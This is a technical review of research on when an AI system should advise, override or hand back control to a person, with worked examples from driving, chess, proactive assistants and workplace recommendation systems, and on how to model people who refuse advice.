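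With two decisions left, the left-hand side of the inequality is −2.54 − (−5.58), or about 3.04. This exceeds the 2.5 gained from the warning alone because Q* also includes the benefit of a possible second warning. The proposition therefore compares a whole course of good advice with permanent silence, and the guaranteed β need not come from this one warning alone. The converse does not hold, since at β = 2.8 the difference of 3.04 still exceeds the cost, but the machine rightly stays silent.

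Solving the problem for many values of β ranks the states by how high β can go before the machine stops advising in them. In the example, a short gap with two decisions left ranks above one with a single decision left, and both rank above any wide gap. Chen and colleagues give an algorithm that learns near-optimal advice for every β at once, without knowing the environment or the person beforehand, so users could choose β themselves. Their bound on the number of episodes needed to learn this grows with the fifth power of the episode's length, compared with the square when only the person's adherence is unknown.

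The same structure appears in research that involves no human. In *Lazy-MDPs* (2022), Jacq, Ferret and colleagues gave a program a "lazy" mode, which leaves the decision to a default policy, and penalised it for choosing its own action instead, so that it would concentrate on critical decisions. If the default policy is the human's, π_H, being lazy is the same as deferring to the human.

*Timing is Everything* (2022) considers a program that receives a penalty for every action and has to learn in which states acting is worthwhile. The penalty can vary with the state and the action, which would suit human users better than a constant β, since a message that is harmless on an empty motorway may be a dangerous distraction at a busy junction.

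### Handing over control for a stretch of time

A cost per intervention is the same for ten scattered overrides as for ten in a row, but scattered overrides demand more of a driver's attention because they involve more handovers. In *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans*, Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues (2020) therefore add up three costs at each step: one for what happens on the road, one for which party is in control, and one for switching control between them.

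Suppose the machine drives better than the person on a quiet stretch of road, reducing the total penalty by 1 per step, while each switch of control adds 2. Taking over and handing back adds 4, so the machine should take over only if the stretch lasts more than four steps. If it already has control when a shorter stretch begins, it should keep control until the stretch ends. Because the best choice depends on who was just driving, Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues include that in the state.

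Their algorithm starts with no information about how the person drives or how the road behaves. It counts the events it observes, estimates a range of plausible probabilities for each, and plans as though the most favourable values in those ranges were true. This optimism leads it to try arrangements it has little data on. Its *regret*, how much worse it does in total than the best switching rule, grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps. Four times as many steps roughly double the regret, so the average regret per step shrinks towards zero.

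Because the algorithm estimates the driver and the road separately, it can reuse its estimates of the road for the next driver. It did about as well with a single simulated driver as a general-purpose algorithm that does not make this distinction, but pooling the road data from ten drivers gave it clearly lower regret.

In these tests the car moved through a three-lane grid with grass, stones and other cars. The machine had trained on roads without traffic. The simulated person judged the next row of cells imperfectly but drove better than the machine in heavy traffic. The algorithm learned to let the machine drive on quiet roads and to hand over to the person when traffic built up. The single-driver test used 20,000 ten-step episodes, far more than would be practical to collect from one person. Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues also assume that switching does not change how people drive,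 and acknowledge that this is often false.

The machine's driving did not change in that work. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Algorithmic Triage*, Straitouri, Singla and colleagues (2021) train the machine and the switching rule together, so that the machine can specialise in the states where it will have control. They use the framework of *options*, in which a higher-level policy chooses which of several lower-level policies acts. Here the switching rule is the higher-level policy, and it chooses between the machine's policy and π_H, which training cannot alter. In each state, the rule compares the expected total cost if the machine acts now with the expected total cost if the person does, and usually picks the option with the lower cost.

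The program first learns from records of the person driving alone, which puts nobody at risk. It then continues learning while sharing control with the person, because switching control between them may affect the person in ways the records do not show.

Straitouri and colleagues tested this on a similar grid in three scenarios, where hitting grass cost 2, a stone 4 and a car 10:

| Scenario | The driver overlooks | The machine overlooks | Cost of control per step |
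|---|---|---|---|
| Different weaknesses | Cars | Grass | None |
| Driver wants to keep control | Cars | Nothing | 1 for the machine |
| Switching distracts the driver | Grass, and cars at the moment of a switch | Stones | 1 for the driver |

In the first two scenarios, the human and machine together did better than either alone. The machine had control about 45% of the time in the first and about 25% in the second, where it took over mainly to avoid danger. This drop does not isolate the effect of the control cost, because the machine's vision also differed between the scenarios. But the machine drove better in the second scenario and still had control less of the time, so the cost evidently mattered.

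In the third scenario, a machine trained to drive alone handed over to the driver because it could not recognise stones. The driver, distracted by the switch, then failed to notice a car. The machine that continued training with the driver learned to keep control at that point. A gate based only on who is more skilled in a state does not account for the danger of the handover itself.

### Software assistants that speak first

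Assistants built on large language models, the programs behind modern chatbots, mostly wait for instructions. Some now watch a screen or a video stream and offer help unasked. In *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey of this work, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) describe the assistant as choosing at each moment whether to stay silent, ask a question, offer help that the user can reject, or act directly.

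Their gate compares the best available intervention with waiting, which keeps the option to speak later, unlike the permanent silence of Proposition 1. In the warning example with two decisions left, warning now is worth 3.04 more than never warning, but only about 2.05 more than waiting one step and then warning if necessary. A gate that ignored the option to speak later would overestimate the benefit of speaking now.

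Tang and colleagues also point out that estimating whether the user needs help is not enough to decide when to intervene. Suppose a suggestion is worth 5 if the user needs help and −1 if not, acting directly is worth 8 or −10, and staying silent is worth 0. If p is the probability that the user needs help, the expected value is 6p − 1 for the suggestion and 18p − 10 for the action. The assistant should stay silent when p is below about 0.17, suggest when it is between 0.17 and 0.75, and act only above 0.75. A better suggestion or a riskier action would change these thresholds even if p stayed the same.

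Apart from its social effects, a question is worth asking only if the answer could change what the assistant does next.

The survey sets limits on interruptions, questions and loss of privacy, and the Lagrangian method gives each limit a penalty weight, as λ does for interventions. The survey treats permission as a strict requirement, so an assistant without authorisation may ask for it but may not act, however large the expected benefit. This prevents the assistant from taking a decision away from the user just because it estimates that doing so would be valuable.

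Such a gate is difficult to learn from ordinary use. Many of the dialogue systems in the survey are already given a turn to speak, so training improves what they say without teaching them when to say nothing. An assistant that can stay silent can learn from a user's rejection of a poor suggestion, but when it stays silent it usually cannot find out whether the user needed help. An assistant that learns only from accepted suggestions will learn to intervene when people readily accept advice, which is not always when they most need it.

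## Choosing what to recommend to someone who will carry on alone

When the machine decides to intervene, it also has to choose which action to recommend. The action an expert would take may be a poor recommendation, because it is often the first step of a plan that the person will have to complete alone if the machine gives no further advice.

For example, a person might face a tree with two decisions. Going left at the first ends the episode with a reward of 0.5. Going right earns nothing immediately and leads to the second decision, between an option worth +1 and an option worth −1. The person goes left at the first decision and would choose at random at the second. An expert would go right and then take the +1.

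| The machine overrides | What happens | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The person goes left | 0.5 |
| The first choice only | Right, then a random choice | 0 |
| The second choice only | The person goes left and never gets there | 0.5 |
| Both choices | Right, then +1 | 1 |

Overriding the person once with the expert's action lowers the expected reward from 0.5 to 0, while overriding twice raises it to 1. "Right" is therefore good advice only if the machine can also override the second choice.

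### Two values for one action

Going right is worth 1 if the best possible decisions follow (the optimal-play value, Q^{π*}) and 0 if this person's decisions follow (Q^{π_H}). If the person would find the +1 with probability p, going right is worth 2p − 1 to them, which exceeds 0.5 only when p is above 0.75.

The reason the person goes left also matters. A short-sighted person who looks only at the immediate reward goes left because they prefer 0.5 to nothing. At the second choice the +1 is immediate, so they take it, and a single override to "right" is therefore worth 1 to them. This person and the one who chooses at random make the same first move, and neither reaches the second choice unaided, so the designer can't tell from records of their unaided behaviour which of them needs help.

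Chess programs have the same two values. Engines such as Stockfish, one of the strongest, evaluate a position on the assumption that both sides play the best moves from there. Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, models how hard it is to find those moves. If the best move beats the second best by Δ, the player finds it with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^{−Δ/Δ₀})

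where Δ₀ is roughly the smallest difference the player can notice. Barthelemy sets it to a whole pawn for beginners and a tenth of a pawn for experts. If the gap is half a pawn at every turn, a beginner finds the best move 62% of the time and an expert 99%. Over eight turns, counting the opponent's replies, which the player must also foresee, the beginner gets the whole line right about 2% of the time and the expert about 95%.

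Barthelemy applied this formula to games from a world championship and did not test it on beginners. The formula also exaggerates the harm, because the best move is hard to find precisely when the second best is nearly as good. A designer needs to know how often people go on to win, which V^{π_H} measures.

*How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (Keren, 2026) reports average chess scores for a program and for people with similar ratings, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5. From positions at move 30 with an expected score of 0.75, a version of Stockfish weakened to a rating of 1500 averaged 0.81 against itself, while people rated 1500 to 1520 averaged only 0.64 against each other online. Even a program with nominally the same playing strength as a person is therefore a poor guide to what a position is worth to that person.

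### The rule for one intervention

Narayanan and colleagues derive that, for a machine that may intervene once, the best action to force is the one with the highest Q^{π_H}. This value is exact here because every later decision follows π_H. The gain from forcing that action, Q^{π_H} − V^{π_H}, is the measure used earlier to find critical states.

After a game, a reviewer can rank its states by this gain to find where help would have been most useful. At the start of the decision tree, the best action under Q^{π_H} is "left", which the person takes anyway, so the gain is zero and the machine need not intervene.

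A machine that helps during the game can't go back and intervene at an earlier moment. Like the car that could override its driver only once per trip, it has to act now or wait for a better moment, which may not come. Mathematicians call this an optimal stopping problem.

Keren measured how much good timing helps, to find out how much a chess cheat could gain from a few engine moves. Two copies of Stockfish, both weakened to a rating of 1500, played each other, and a full-strength copy rated 3190 occasionally chose a move for White. One version of the helper intervened whenever its move improved the expected score by more than a fixed threshold. Another version estimated how intervening would affect the final result, given that weak play would follow, and compared this with the estimated value of waiting.

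| Help for White | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.515 |
| One move, at random | 0.512 |
| Five moves, at random | 0.585 |
| One move, fixed threshold | 0.656 |
| One move, compared with waiting | 0.705 |
| Two moves, fixed thresholds | 0.762 |
| Two moves, compared with waiting | 0.822 |

One superhuman move at a well-chosen moment helped more than five at random moments, and a single random one didn't help at all. Comparing the gain from helping now with the estimated gain from waiting worked better than using a fixed threshold, even though the estimate was crude. Keren trained the estimate on the largest later gain in each stored game, which a helper playing live could not have identified. The estimate therefore overstates the gain from waiting, but the rule includes an adjustable margin that can offset the error.

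The helper always played the strong engine's preferred move, so these results are about when to help, not what to recommend. Keren expects smaller gains for people, who waste more of their advantages, and estimates a score of about 0.63 with one well-timed move, instead of 0.71.

### Why the rule is only approximate for several interventions

Q^{π_H} assumes that the person carries on alone, and the decision tree shows what can go wrong when the machine can intervene again. Forcing "right" at the start has a gain of 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. Forcing the +1 at the second choice has a gain of 1 − 0 = 1. The gains add up to 0.5, the improvement from 0.5 to 1.

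In general, the total improvement equals the sum of the gains Q^{π_H} − V^{π_H} from the interventions, averaged over the episodes that occur with the machine's help. A machine that intervenes only when the immediate gain is positive never makes the first move of this plan, so it never reaches the state where it could gain 1.

Narayanan and colleagues use Q^{π_H} anyway, because the value under the effective policy is much harder to compute. Their gate intervenes when the gain exceeds a threshold, which they adjust to meet an intervention budget. They describe the method as a heuristic and expect the approximation to work when interventions are rare, since the games then stay close to unaided ones.

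Another option is to learn the values from the joint results of the person and machine. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) did this with a simulated chess team. One member was Maia, a program from *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) that imitates human players. The other was Leela, which learned by playing itself, in a version about as strong as Maia. When the two disagreed about a move, a "manager" chose between their suggestions. Against a version of Stockfish, Maia alone scored 0.40 and Leela alone 0.35.

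The first manager was a stronger Stockfish, which picked whichever move would be better if it played on alone. With this manager, the team scored 0.48. Letting it search much further ahead raised the team's score to only about 0.50, although at the deepest setting the same engine would have scored 0.94 playing alone. The deeper search made its evaluations more accurate for a game it would finish alone, but the team was going to play the remaining moves.

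Shoresh and Loewenstein then trained a manager on the team's own results. At each disagreement, they played out the game from both moves, with the current manager choosing between Maia and Leela, and used the outcomes to train the next manager. The resulting manager scored 0.54, significantly more than the expert, although it saw only the position and not the two suggested moves.

The result fits the decision tree, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the values the managers used, because the managers also differed in other ways. When Shoresh and Loewenstein paired Maia with a somewhat stronger Leela, the expert did better than the trained manager. With still stronger versions of Leela, neither manager's team beat Leela alone. Shoresh and Loewenstein suggest that the weaker partner then has only a few important moves to contribute, which makes those moves hard to learn.

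### Simulated chess games

Narayanan and colleagues tested their rule with the human model described earlier, using 500,000 random positions from online games, 100,000 at each of five ratings from 800 to 2400. In each position they tried three moves: the one the person had played, Stockfish's choice, and the move with the highest predicted value for a player of that rating, which they call Valuemax. The human model then played out the rest of the game 64 times, playing both sides.

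Valuemax did best at every rating. For 800-rated players, its win rate was more than 2 percentage points higher than that of Stockfish's move, and for 2400-rated players it was about 0.3 points higher. The gap should shrink as players get stronger, because Q^{π_H} gets closer to Q^{π*}.

These gains are small partly because the moments were random. The test is also somewhat circular, because the same model chose the Valuemax moves and played out the games used to evaluate them. If the model underestimates how well weak players handle complicated positions, it will steer them away from those positions, and the simulated games will appear to confirm its choices.

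Narayanan and colleagues also simulated whole games with repeated interventions, 2,560 for each combination of rating, threshold and type of advice. For 800-rated players, Valuemax's advice beat Stockfish's as long as the machine made no more than about half of the player's moves. For 2400-rated players, it did so only up to about 5% of moves. Stockfish's advice did better at every rating when the machine made a larger share of the moves.

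Both parts of this result follow from the tree. The optimal-play value becomes the better guide when the machine makes most of the moves, because the machine can then finish the plans it starts. A strong player can finish more of those plans unaided, so Stockfish needs fewer interventions to match the other method. But both methods are approximations, and a method that used the value under the effective policy might beat them.

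When the machine made about 5% of the moves for 800-rated players, it intervened disproportionately often in positions where the opponent's king was exposed. This pattern was weaker for stronger players. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that beginners need help finishing an attack, while strong players already know how to deliver checkmate.

### Twenty chess players

Narayanan and colleagues then replaced the simulated player with real ones. They recruited 20 people through local chess clubs, and each played 30 games, 600 in total. Detecting the small average differences seen in the simulation could have taken tens of thousands of games. They therefore looked for positions where the model predicted that Valuemax's move would beat both Stockfish's move and the player's usual choice by at least 20 percentage points, and drew 20 of these at random for each of the five ratings.

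Each participant played ten games after a human move, ten after Stockfish's move and ten after the Valuemax move. The move was played automatically, and the participant took over from the resulting position. The opponent was the human model, set to the rating of the position.

| Participants' ratings | Number of people | Valuemax compared with Stockfish's move |
|---|---|---|
| 800–1600 | 7 | Significantly better, by more than 35 points |
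| 1600–2000 | 6 | Significantly better |
| 2000–2400 | 7 | No difference found |

For players below 2000, Valuemax also significantly beat the human move. The study therefore supports the main idea that in some positions the strongest engine's move leaves an ordinary player worse off than a move chosen for that player, and that the model can find some of these positions. The simulation could not establish this on its own, because real people can play better or worse than the model predicts.

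Because the positions were chosen for their large predicted gaps, the 35 points don't measure the average benefit in an ordinary game. Choosing positions this way also tends to pick cases in which the model has overestimated the gap. This may partly explain the result for the strongest players, for whom the model had also predicted a gap of at least 20 points. Narayanan and colleagues add that strong players are particularly hard to model. With 70 games per type of move in that group, the margin of error on the difference is roughly 17 points either way, so a small advantage for either type of move could easily have gone unnoticed.

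The platform made the recommended move itself, so the study measured the quality of overrides rather than advice, which people might have refused. It also did not test when to intervene, because the experimenters had chosen the moments in advance.

V^{π_H} depends on both the player's and the opponent's mistakes, so a Valuemax move can be good because an opponent of that rating is likely to answer it badly. In the study, the opponent was the same model that had predicted those answers, so the study tested only the model's predictions about the player against real people.

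### Chess partners for weaker players

A machine that shares a whole game with a weaker partner has to prepare repeatedly for the partner's moves. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) studied this with two team versions of chess. In the tag-team version, a coin toss before each move decides whether the strong or the weak partner plays it. In "hand and brain", the strong partner names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak partner chooses a move with it. The paper mentions that the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura, when naming pieces for a weaker partner, often prefers a slightly worse move that suits the partner better.

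The weak partner was a version of Maia that imitates players rated 1100. Hamade and colleagues built three strong partners for it. The first searches ahead using only Maia's predictions of moves and results. The second simulates the moves each player would make under every outcome of the next two coin tosses, then picks the move with the best average chance of winning. The third is a copy of Leela with extra training in the team games.

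All three beat an ordinary Leela that had the same weak partner. The coin-toss planner won 66.5% of the points in the tag-team version, and the Maia-based searcher won about 60% in hand and brain. Playing well with a weak partner evidently takes different skills from playing well alone, since both lost heavily to Leela in normal one-against-one chess, where the planner won 14% of the points and the searcher 0.5%.

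In the tag-team games, each of the planner's moves gave up 1.37 percentage points of winning chances on average, about 0.2 more than Leela's 1.16. But the planner's weak partner gave up only 3.37 points per move, about 0.8 less than the 4.21 given up by Leela's weak partner.

Only part of that gap came from helping the partner, because the planner also set traps for the weak player on the other team. In hand and brain, the Maia-based searcher caused its partner to play slightly worse moves than the partner would have chosen alone, and it seems to have won partly by provoking larger mistakes from the opponents. Drivers and patients have no opponent to trick, so these scores probably overstate what the same methods could achieve outside competitive games.

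The partners also had to suit the individual. When Hamade and colleagues paired coin-toss planners built for a generic player with models of 23 particular people, the median score fell to 53.3%, although the planners still significantly beat Leela with 18 of the models. The strong partners built for Maia lost when a weakened Stockfish of similar strength replaced it. A partner built on a model with the right level of skill but the wrong kind of mistakes did not help, just as the copilots trained on a laggy pilot could not help one that ignored gravity.

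Hamade and colleagues did not test human players. People have since played hand and brain with an AI partner in *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025), but that study is about when they switch between the two roles.

### Changing the rewards instead of the action

A designer who cannot force an action may still be able to make it more attractive. Yu and Ho study this problem in *Environment Design for Biased Decision Makers* (2022), and Narayanan and colleagues built on their work. Yu and Ho describe people by how they weigh future rewards. A short-sighted person ignores rewards more than a certain number of steps away. A person with *present bias* gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt). Such a person may prefer 10 dollars today to 11 tomorrow, yet prefer 11 dollars in 101 days to 10 in 100.

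The designer can use a limited budget to change the rewards before the person starts, as a website does when it introduces badges, or to offer a bonus at the moment of choice, which Yu and Ho call an action nudge. The smallest bonus that works is the difference between the value the person sees in their preferred action and the value they see in the one the designer wants. In the decision tree, the short-sighted person sees 0.5 on the left and 0 on the right, so a bonus just above 0.5 sends them right, and they then take the +1 without further help.

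Yu and Ho prove that a designer who wrongly assumes people plan ahead perfectly can get an arbitrarily small fraction of the reward that the correct model would have brought. Finding the best changes is computationally hard in general, but for nudges they calculate in advance how much nudging each action requires, then solve a standard MDP with a limit on the average amount.

An experiment tested both methods on 300 online workers, who moved around a grid collecting points and could see the rewards only one, two or three squares ahead. Changing the rewards raised the average total by 142.9 points and nudges raised it by 119.2. After subtracting the penalties for intervening, 73.7 and 50.3 points respectively, the net gain was about 69 points for each method. The workers and the designer wanted the same points, so a designer who assumed that the workers planned perfectly would have changed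 nothing.

The workers were short-sighted because the game hid the rewards from them. A nudge therefore also gave them information they lacked, and the experiment can't separate the effect of that information from the effect of the bonus. Someone who knows about a distant reward and still prefers the nearer one might respond differently.

In simulations, the methods could also steer people towards goals opposed to their own, although this generally took a larger budget. Yu and Ho suggest limits on the changes a designer may make, to protect people from such uses.

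The short-sighted model correctly predicted 53.8% of the workers' moves in the unmodified games, compared with 33.2% for a model of perfect planning. With nudges, the short-sighted model's accuracy rose to 68.7%, probably because workers followed the messages. Even then, nearly a third of the moves differed from those the designer had planned for.

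## Advice that the person may refuse

A machine that can only recommend an action has to plan for the chance that the person will do something else. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe that chance with a single number, the adherence level θ:

π_eff(a|s) = θ π_alg(a|s) + (1 − θ) π_H(a|s)

Here π_alg is the policy the machine recommends and π_eff is the effective policy. At θ = 1 the person follows every recommendation, and at θ = 0 they act as they would without the machine. The formula treats every refusal as random, whether it comes from mistrust, habit or better information, because the designer usually can't tell these reasons apart.

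Averaging over the person's response, as described earlier, turns this into an ordinary MDP. If the machine recommends a in state s, the chance of reaching s' is

θ p(s'|s, a) + (1 − θ) Σ_b π_H(b|s) p(s'|s, b)

and the reward is a mixture of the same kind. Only the first term depends on the recommendation. The machine should therefore recommend the action that would be best if the person accepted it now but might refuse later advice. If patients arrive independently and treating one has no effect on the next, there are no later consequences to consider, and the best recommendation is the same for every θ above zero.

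### The decision tree with refusals

*Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026) applies the same idea to the decision tree from the previous section, where going left is worth 0.5 and going right leads to a choice between +1 and −1. In the paper, α is the adherence level.

Suppose the machine recommends the expert's action at both choices. With probability 1 − α, the person refuses the first recommendation, goes left and gets 0.5. With probability α they go right, and the machine then recommends the +1. They accept with probability α, and otherwise choose at random, which is worth 0 on average. The expected reward is

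α² + (1 − α)/2

At α = 0.3 this is 0.44, which is worse than the 0.5 the person gets unaided. The advice helps only when α exceeds 1/2, and it does the most harm when the person follows a quarter of it (α = 1/4).

A machine that has the value of α can avoid this loss. With its help, the second choice is worth α to the person, so the machine should recommend "right" if α is above 1/2, and otherwise recommend "left" or stay silent. The expected reward then stays at 0.5 until α reaches 1/2 and rises from there.

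Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that the range of θ always splits into a finite number of intervals, with a single recommendation policy that is best throughout each one. In the top interval, the best policy is the one that assumes full compliance, so a designer can ignore refusals if they are rare enough. If recommending the person's usual actions is best at some θ, it is also best at every lower θ.

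They also prove that with the best advice for each θ, the expected return never falls as θ rises. Suppose one person follows 80% of recommendations and another follows 40%. The machine can give the first person the second person's advice half the time and otherwise recommend what the first person would have done anyway. This reproduces the second person's results, so the best advice for the first person must do at least as well.

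If the designer knows only a range for θ, the advice for the lowest value in the range has the best worst case. In the tree, if the designer knows only that α lies between 0.4 and 0.9, the machine should recommend "left". This is cautious, since recommending the expert's actions would have earned 0.86 at α = 0.9.

### What it costs to ignore refusals

Fixed advice has no such guarantee, as the dip at α = 1/4 shows, and the loss can be much larger than in the tree. In the earlier example of a doctor and a new treatment, each period counted half as much as the one before. Suppose instead that each counts 0.999 times as much. The usual treatment is then worth about 998, and the new one, with correct follow-up, about 0.1 more. A doctor who follows 99% of recommendations will start the new treatment and then fall back on old habits about one time in a hundred. This loses 2 in every later period,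 or about 2,000 in total, so recommending the new treatment loses about 20 on average for a possible gain of 0.1. As the weight on later periods approaches 1, the loss grows without limit. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet use this to prove their result, mentioned earlier, about arbitrarily large losses.

To see how much refusals matter in less extreme cases, they computed two small examples. In the first, a machine wears out in stages until it breaks. It earns 20 per period while it works, less during repairs and nothing when broken. In the second, a patient has one of five levels of illness and receives a low, medium or high dose of a drug. These doses are worth 20, 15 and 10 per period, respectively, because stronger treatment is more invasive, and death is worth nothing. If the advice is always followed, it is best to recommend the low dose at the two mildest levels and the high dose at the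 others.

| Problem | What the person does unaided | Largest loss from assuming full compliance | Adherence level from which there is no loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Never repairs it | 13.34% | 0.88 |
| Patient | Always gives the low dose | 6.52% | 0.82 |
| Patient | Always gives the medium dose | 0.97% | 0.51 |
| Patient | Always gives the high dose | Close to 0 | 0.20 |

The losses are relative to the best advice for the same person, and they depend heavily on what the person does after refusing. A doctor who always gives the high dose already treats the sickest patients correctly, so refusing advice does little harm to those patients. In the machine example, the largest loss fell from 13.34% to 4.01% with a more sensible operator who repairs the machine once it has broken.

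Both problems are small, and the designer knows θ and π_H exactly. Even so, the results suggest that it is useful to compute how a system's advice would perform at a range of adherence levels before releasing the system, as Grand-Clément and Pauphilet recommend.

### What people do after refusing

Models with the same value of θ can predict different behaviour because they define refusal differently. In the formula above, which Dieckow and Murena also use, a person who refuses falls back on π_H and may still take the recommended action. Chen and colleagues define θ as the total probability that the person takes the recommended action. In their model, a person who refuses always chooses one of the other actions, in the same relative proportions as under π_H.

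Suppose a car recommends braking to the two drivers from the first section, and θ is 0.5 for both:

| Driver | Chance of braking unaided | After advice, if refusing means falling back on π_H | After advice, if refusing means doing something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distracted | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Attentive | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.5 |

In the last column, a recommendation to brake makes the attentive driver much less likely to brake. Chen and colleagues prove that higher adherence never lowers the best achievable value, but they exclude such cases by assuming that advice never reduces the chance of the recommended action. Without this assumption, a machine could exploit contrary people by recommending the opposite of the intended action. If drivers told to hold speed do so only 10% of the time and brake otherwise, the machine could use that advice to get them to brake 90% of the time, and higher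 adherence would make the result worse.

The definition also affects how a designer estimates θ from records. The distracted driver brakes at a short gap with probability 0.4 unaided and 0.8 after a warning. θ is therefore 0.8 under Chen and colleagues' definition and 2/3 under the other, which assumes that the driver still brakes 40% of the time when ignoring the warning.

Neither definition covers someone who follows advice partway, such as a driver who accelerates by half the recommended amount. *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) allows for this by specifying the probability of every possible action for each recommendation and context. This requires more estimation. With ten thermostat settings, each of the ten recommendations needs nine probabilities, so there are 90 to estimate in every context instead of a single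 adherence level.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) describes a response to advice that a mixture of following and ignoring it does not capture. A driver who hears a recommended turn may infer that there is traffic ahead and take a different route altogether, so the advice changes the driver's plan without being followed.

### Learning the adherence level

UCB-AD, Chen and colleagues' algorithm for learning θ, starts from the assumption that the person will follow all advice, and computes the best advice on that basis. After each episode, it counts how often the person followed each recommendation in each state. It estimates θ from these counts and adds a margin for error, so that the estimate is very probably no lower than the true value. The margin shrinks as observations accumulate.

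This optimism works because higher adherence never lowers the best achievable value, so overestimating θ also overestimates that value. If the person follows the advice about as often as predicted, the advice is close to the best possible. If they refuse more often than predicted, the learner uses those refusals to lower its estimate of θ.

Chen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the number of episodes in which the advice falls short of the best by more than ε is at most of the order of

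H²S²A/ε²

where H is the number of steps in an episode, S the number of states and A the number of actions. Halving the permitted shortfall therefore quadruples the bound. The proof also gives a tighter version, in which one factor of S becomes the largest number of states that can follow a single recommendation. This is often far smaller than S.

The experiments tested UCB-AD on a version of the game Flappy Bird with 140 positions, where a player steers a bird past walls and collects stars. One simulated player went for the stars in the next column, while the other concentrated on avoiding the walls there. Both followed most advice with probability 0.9, but followed advice to climb steeply with probability 0.7. UCB-AD had lower regret than EULER, a general-purpose learning algorithm, even though the comparison left out 300,000 practice episodes that EULER needed first. However, some of this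 advantage comes from the fact that UCB-AD was given the rules of the game and the players' policies from the start.

These tests ran for 200,000 episodes with one player and 800,000 with the other. No real person would play that many games, and a person's willingness to take advice would probably change long before the end. *A Q-learning Approach for Adherence-Aware Recommendations* (2023) removes the need to know the environment by learning the adherence level and the value of each recommendation together as the person acts.

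Dieckow and Murena try to learn about a new user within a single task. Their assistant starts with a range of possible users, each with a certain fallback policy and willingness to accept suggestions, and a probability for each. At every step it draws several users from this range, works out the best suggestion for each one, and picks among those suggestions at random. It then observes what the real user does and updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule. If the assistant suggests ã and the user does a, the likelihood of that action is

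α·1{a = ã} + (1 − α) π_H(a|s)

where the first term counts only if a is the suggested action.

Suppose the distracted driver's α is either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal odds, and the car suggests braking. The driver brakes with probability 0.52 if α is 0.2 and 0.88 if α is 0.8, so braking raises the probability that α is 0.8 from 50% to 63%. The driver holds speed with probability 0.48 if α is 0.2 and 0.12 if α is 0.8, so holding speed lowers it from 50% to 20%. An acceptance is weaker evidence than a refusal because the driver might have braked anyway. For the attentive driver, who brakes nine times out of ten unaided, an acceptance would raise the probability only to 52%. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet point out that if the advice matches what the person would have done, there is no way to tell whether they followed it.

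Dieckow and Murena tested the assistant on simulated users who had to reach a target on a grid but were drawn to some landmarks and repelled by others. In one layout with strongly repellent areas, the assistant did significantly better than one that always suggested the expert's action, when users accepted at most 30% of suggestions. It also matched an assistant that knew the user's parameters in advance. With a user who moved at random, it did about as well as always suggesting the expert's action.

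In tests that deliberately gave an assistant the wrong α, performance suffered most when the assumed value was much too high. This agrees with the advice to plan for the lowest plausible adherence. The tests used no human participants. The assistant may also have to compute new plans at every step, which could be slow in larger problems.

### Overridden advice in shops and warehouses

People refuse a good deal of advice at work. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) studied a car parts retailer whose software recommended products to remove from the shelves. According to Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, the merchants overrode 71.24% of its recommendations.

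Kesavan and Kushwaha had the company ignore these overrides in randomly chosen stores and respect them in others. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) reports that the trial lasted 12 months and covered more than 30,000 products. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall, but raised it by more than 23% for products new to the market. The software had little sales history for these products, while the merchants could ask suppliers how they were selling. Most products were older, so the losses outweighed the gains.

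The adherence-aware MDP can represent refusals that help, but only when the machine's advice is not the best available. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet give a variant of the treatment example in which the doctor's own follow-up is better than the recommended one. A doctor who follows half the advice gets 0.775, compared with 0.5 unaided and 0.55 with full compliance. If the machine's model were correct and complete, refusals could never improve on full compliance. The merchants had information about new products that the software lacked, so their refusals were not random, and a single θ for all products would not capture this.

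*Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports far fewer refusals among workers packing orders for the Chinese retailer Alibaba, who departed from the software's instructions for 5.8% of packages. Some of these workers had information that the software lacked. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet give the example of which items could be folded or squeezed into a smaller box. Others switched to a larger box because they could not, or did not want to, carry out a complicated packing plan.

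Sun and colleagues trained a model to predict when workers would switch to a larger box, and changed the instructions for those packages in advance. In a large randomised trial, this reduced the rate of switching for the targeted packages from 29.5% to 23.8%, and their average packing time by 4.5%.

A constant θ can't explain this improvement if each package is a separate decision, because the best advice would then be the same at every adherence level. The advice had to change because workers are more likely to refuse some instructions than others. Suppose a tight box is worth 10 and workers accept it half the time, a looser box is worth 8 and they accept it 90% of the time, and a refusal leads to a result worth 4. Recommending the tight box is then worth 7 on average, and recommending the looser box is worth 7.6. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that their method still works when θ depends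 on both the state and the recommendation, so it could also represent doctors who tend to accept small dose changes and reject large ones.

Companies can also block some refusals instead of adapting to them. In *Human Machine Interaction in Pricing*, Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues report two experiments at the online fashion retailer Zalando, covering more than 700,000 products. Algorithms set most of Zalando's prices, and managers can override them. The first experiment blocked overrides for products where a forecast of profit margins indicated that the managers' changes would do badly.

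### When trust changes the answer

A common objection to all these models is that adherence changes. A person who has just received bad advice may ignore the next recommendation, even if it is good. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) studies this in a series of problems, such as medical diagnoses. Users decide alone, see the AI's advice and revise their answer. They then learn who was right, and rate their trust from 0 to 10 before the next problem.

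If trust affects adherence, the designer can add it to the state. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) does this with two levels of trust, and estimates how a robot's successes, and its responses to failure, move people between them:

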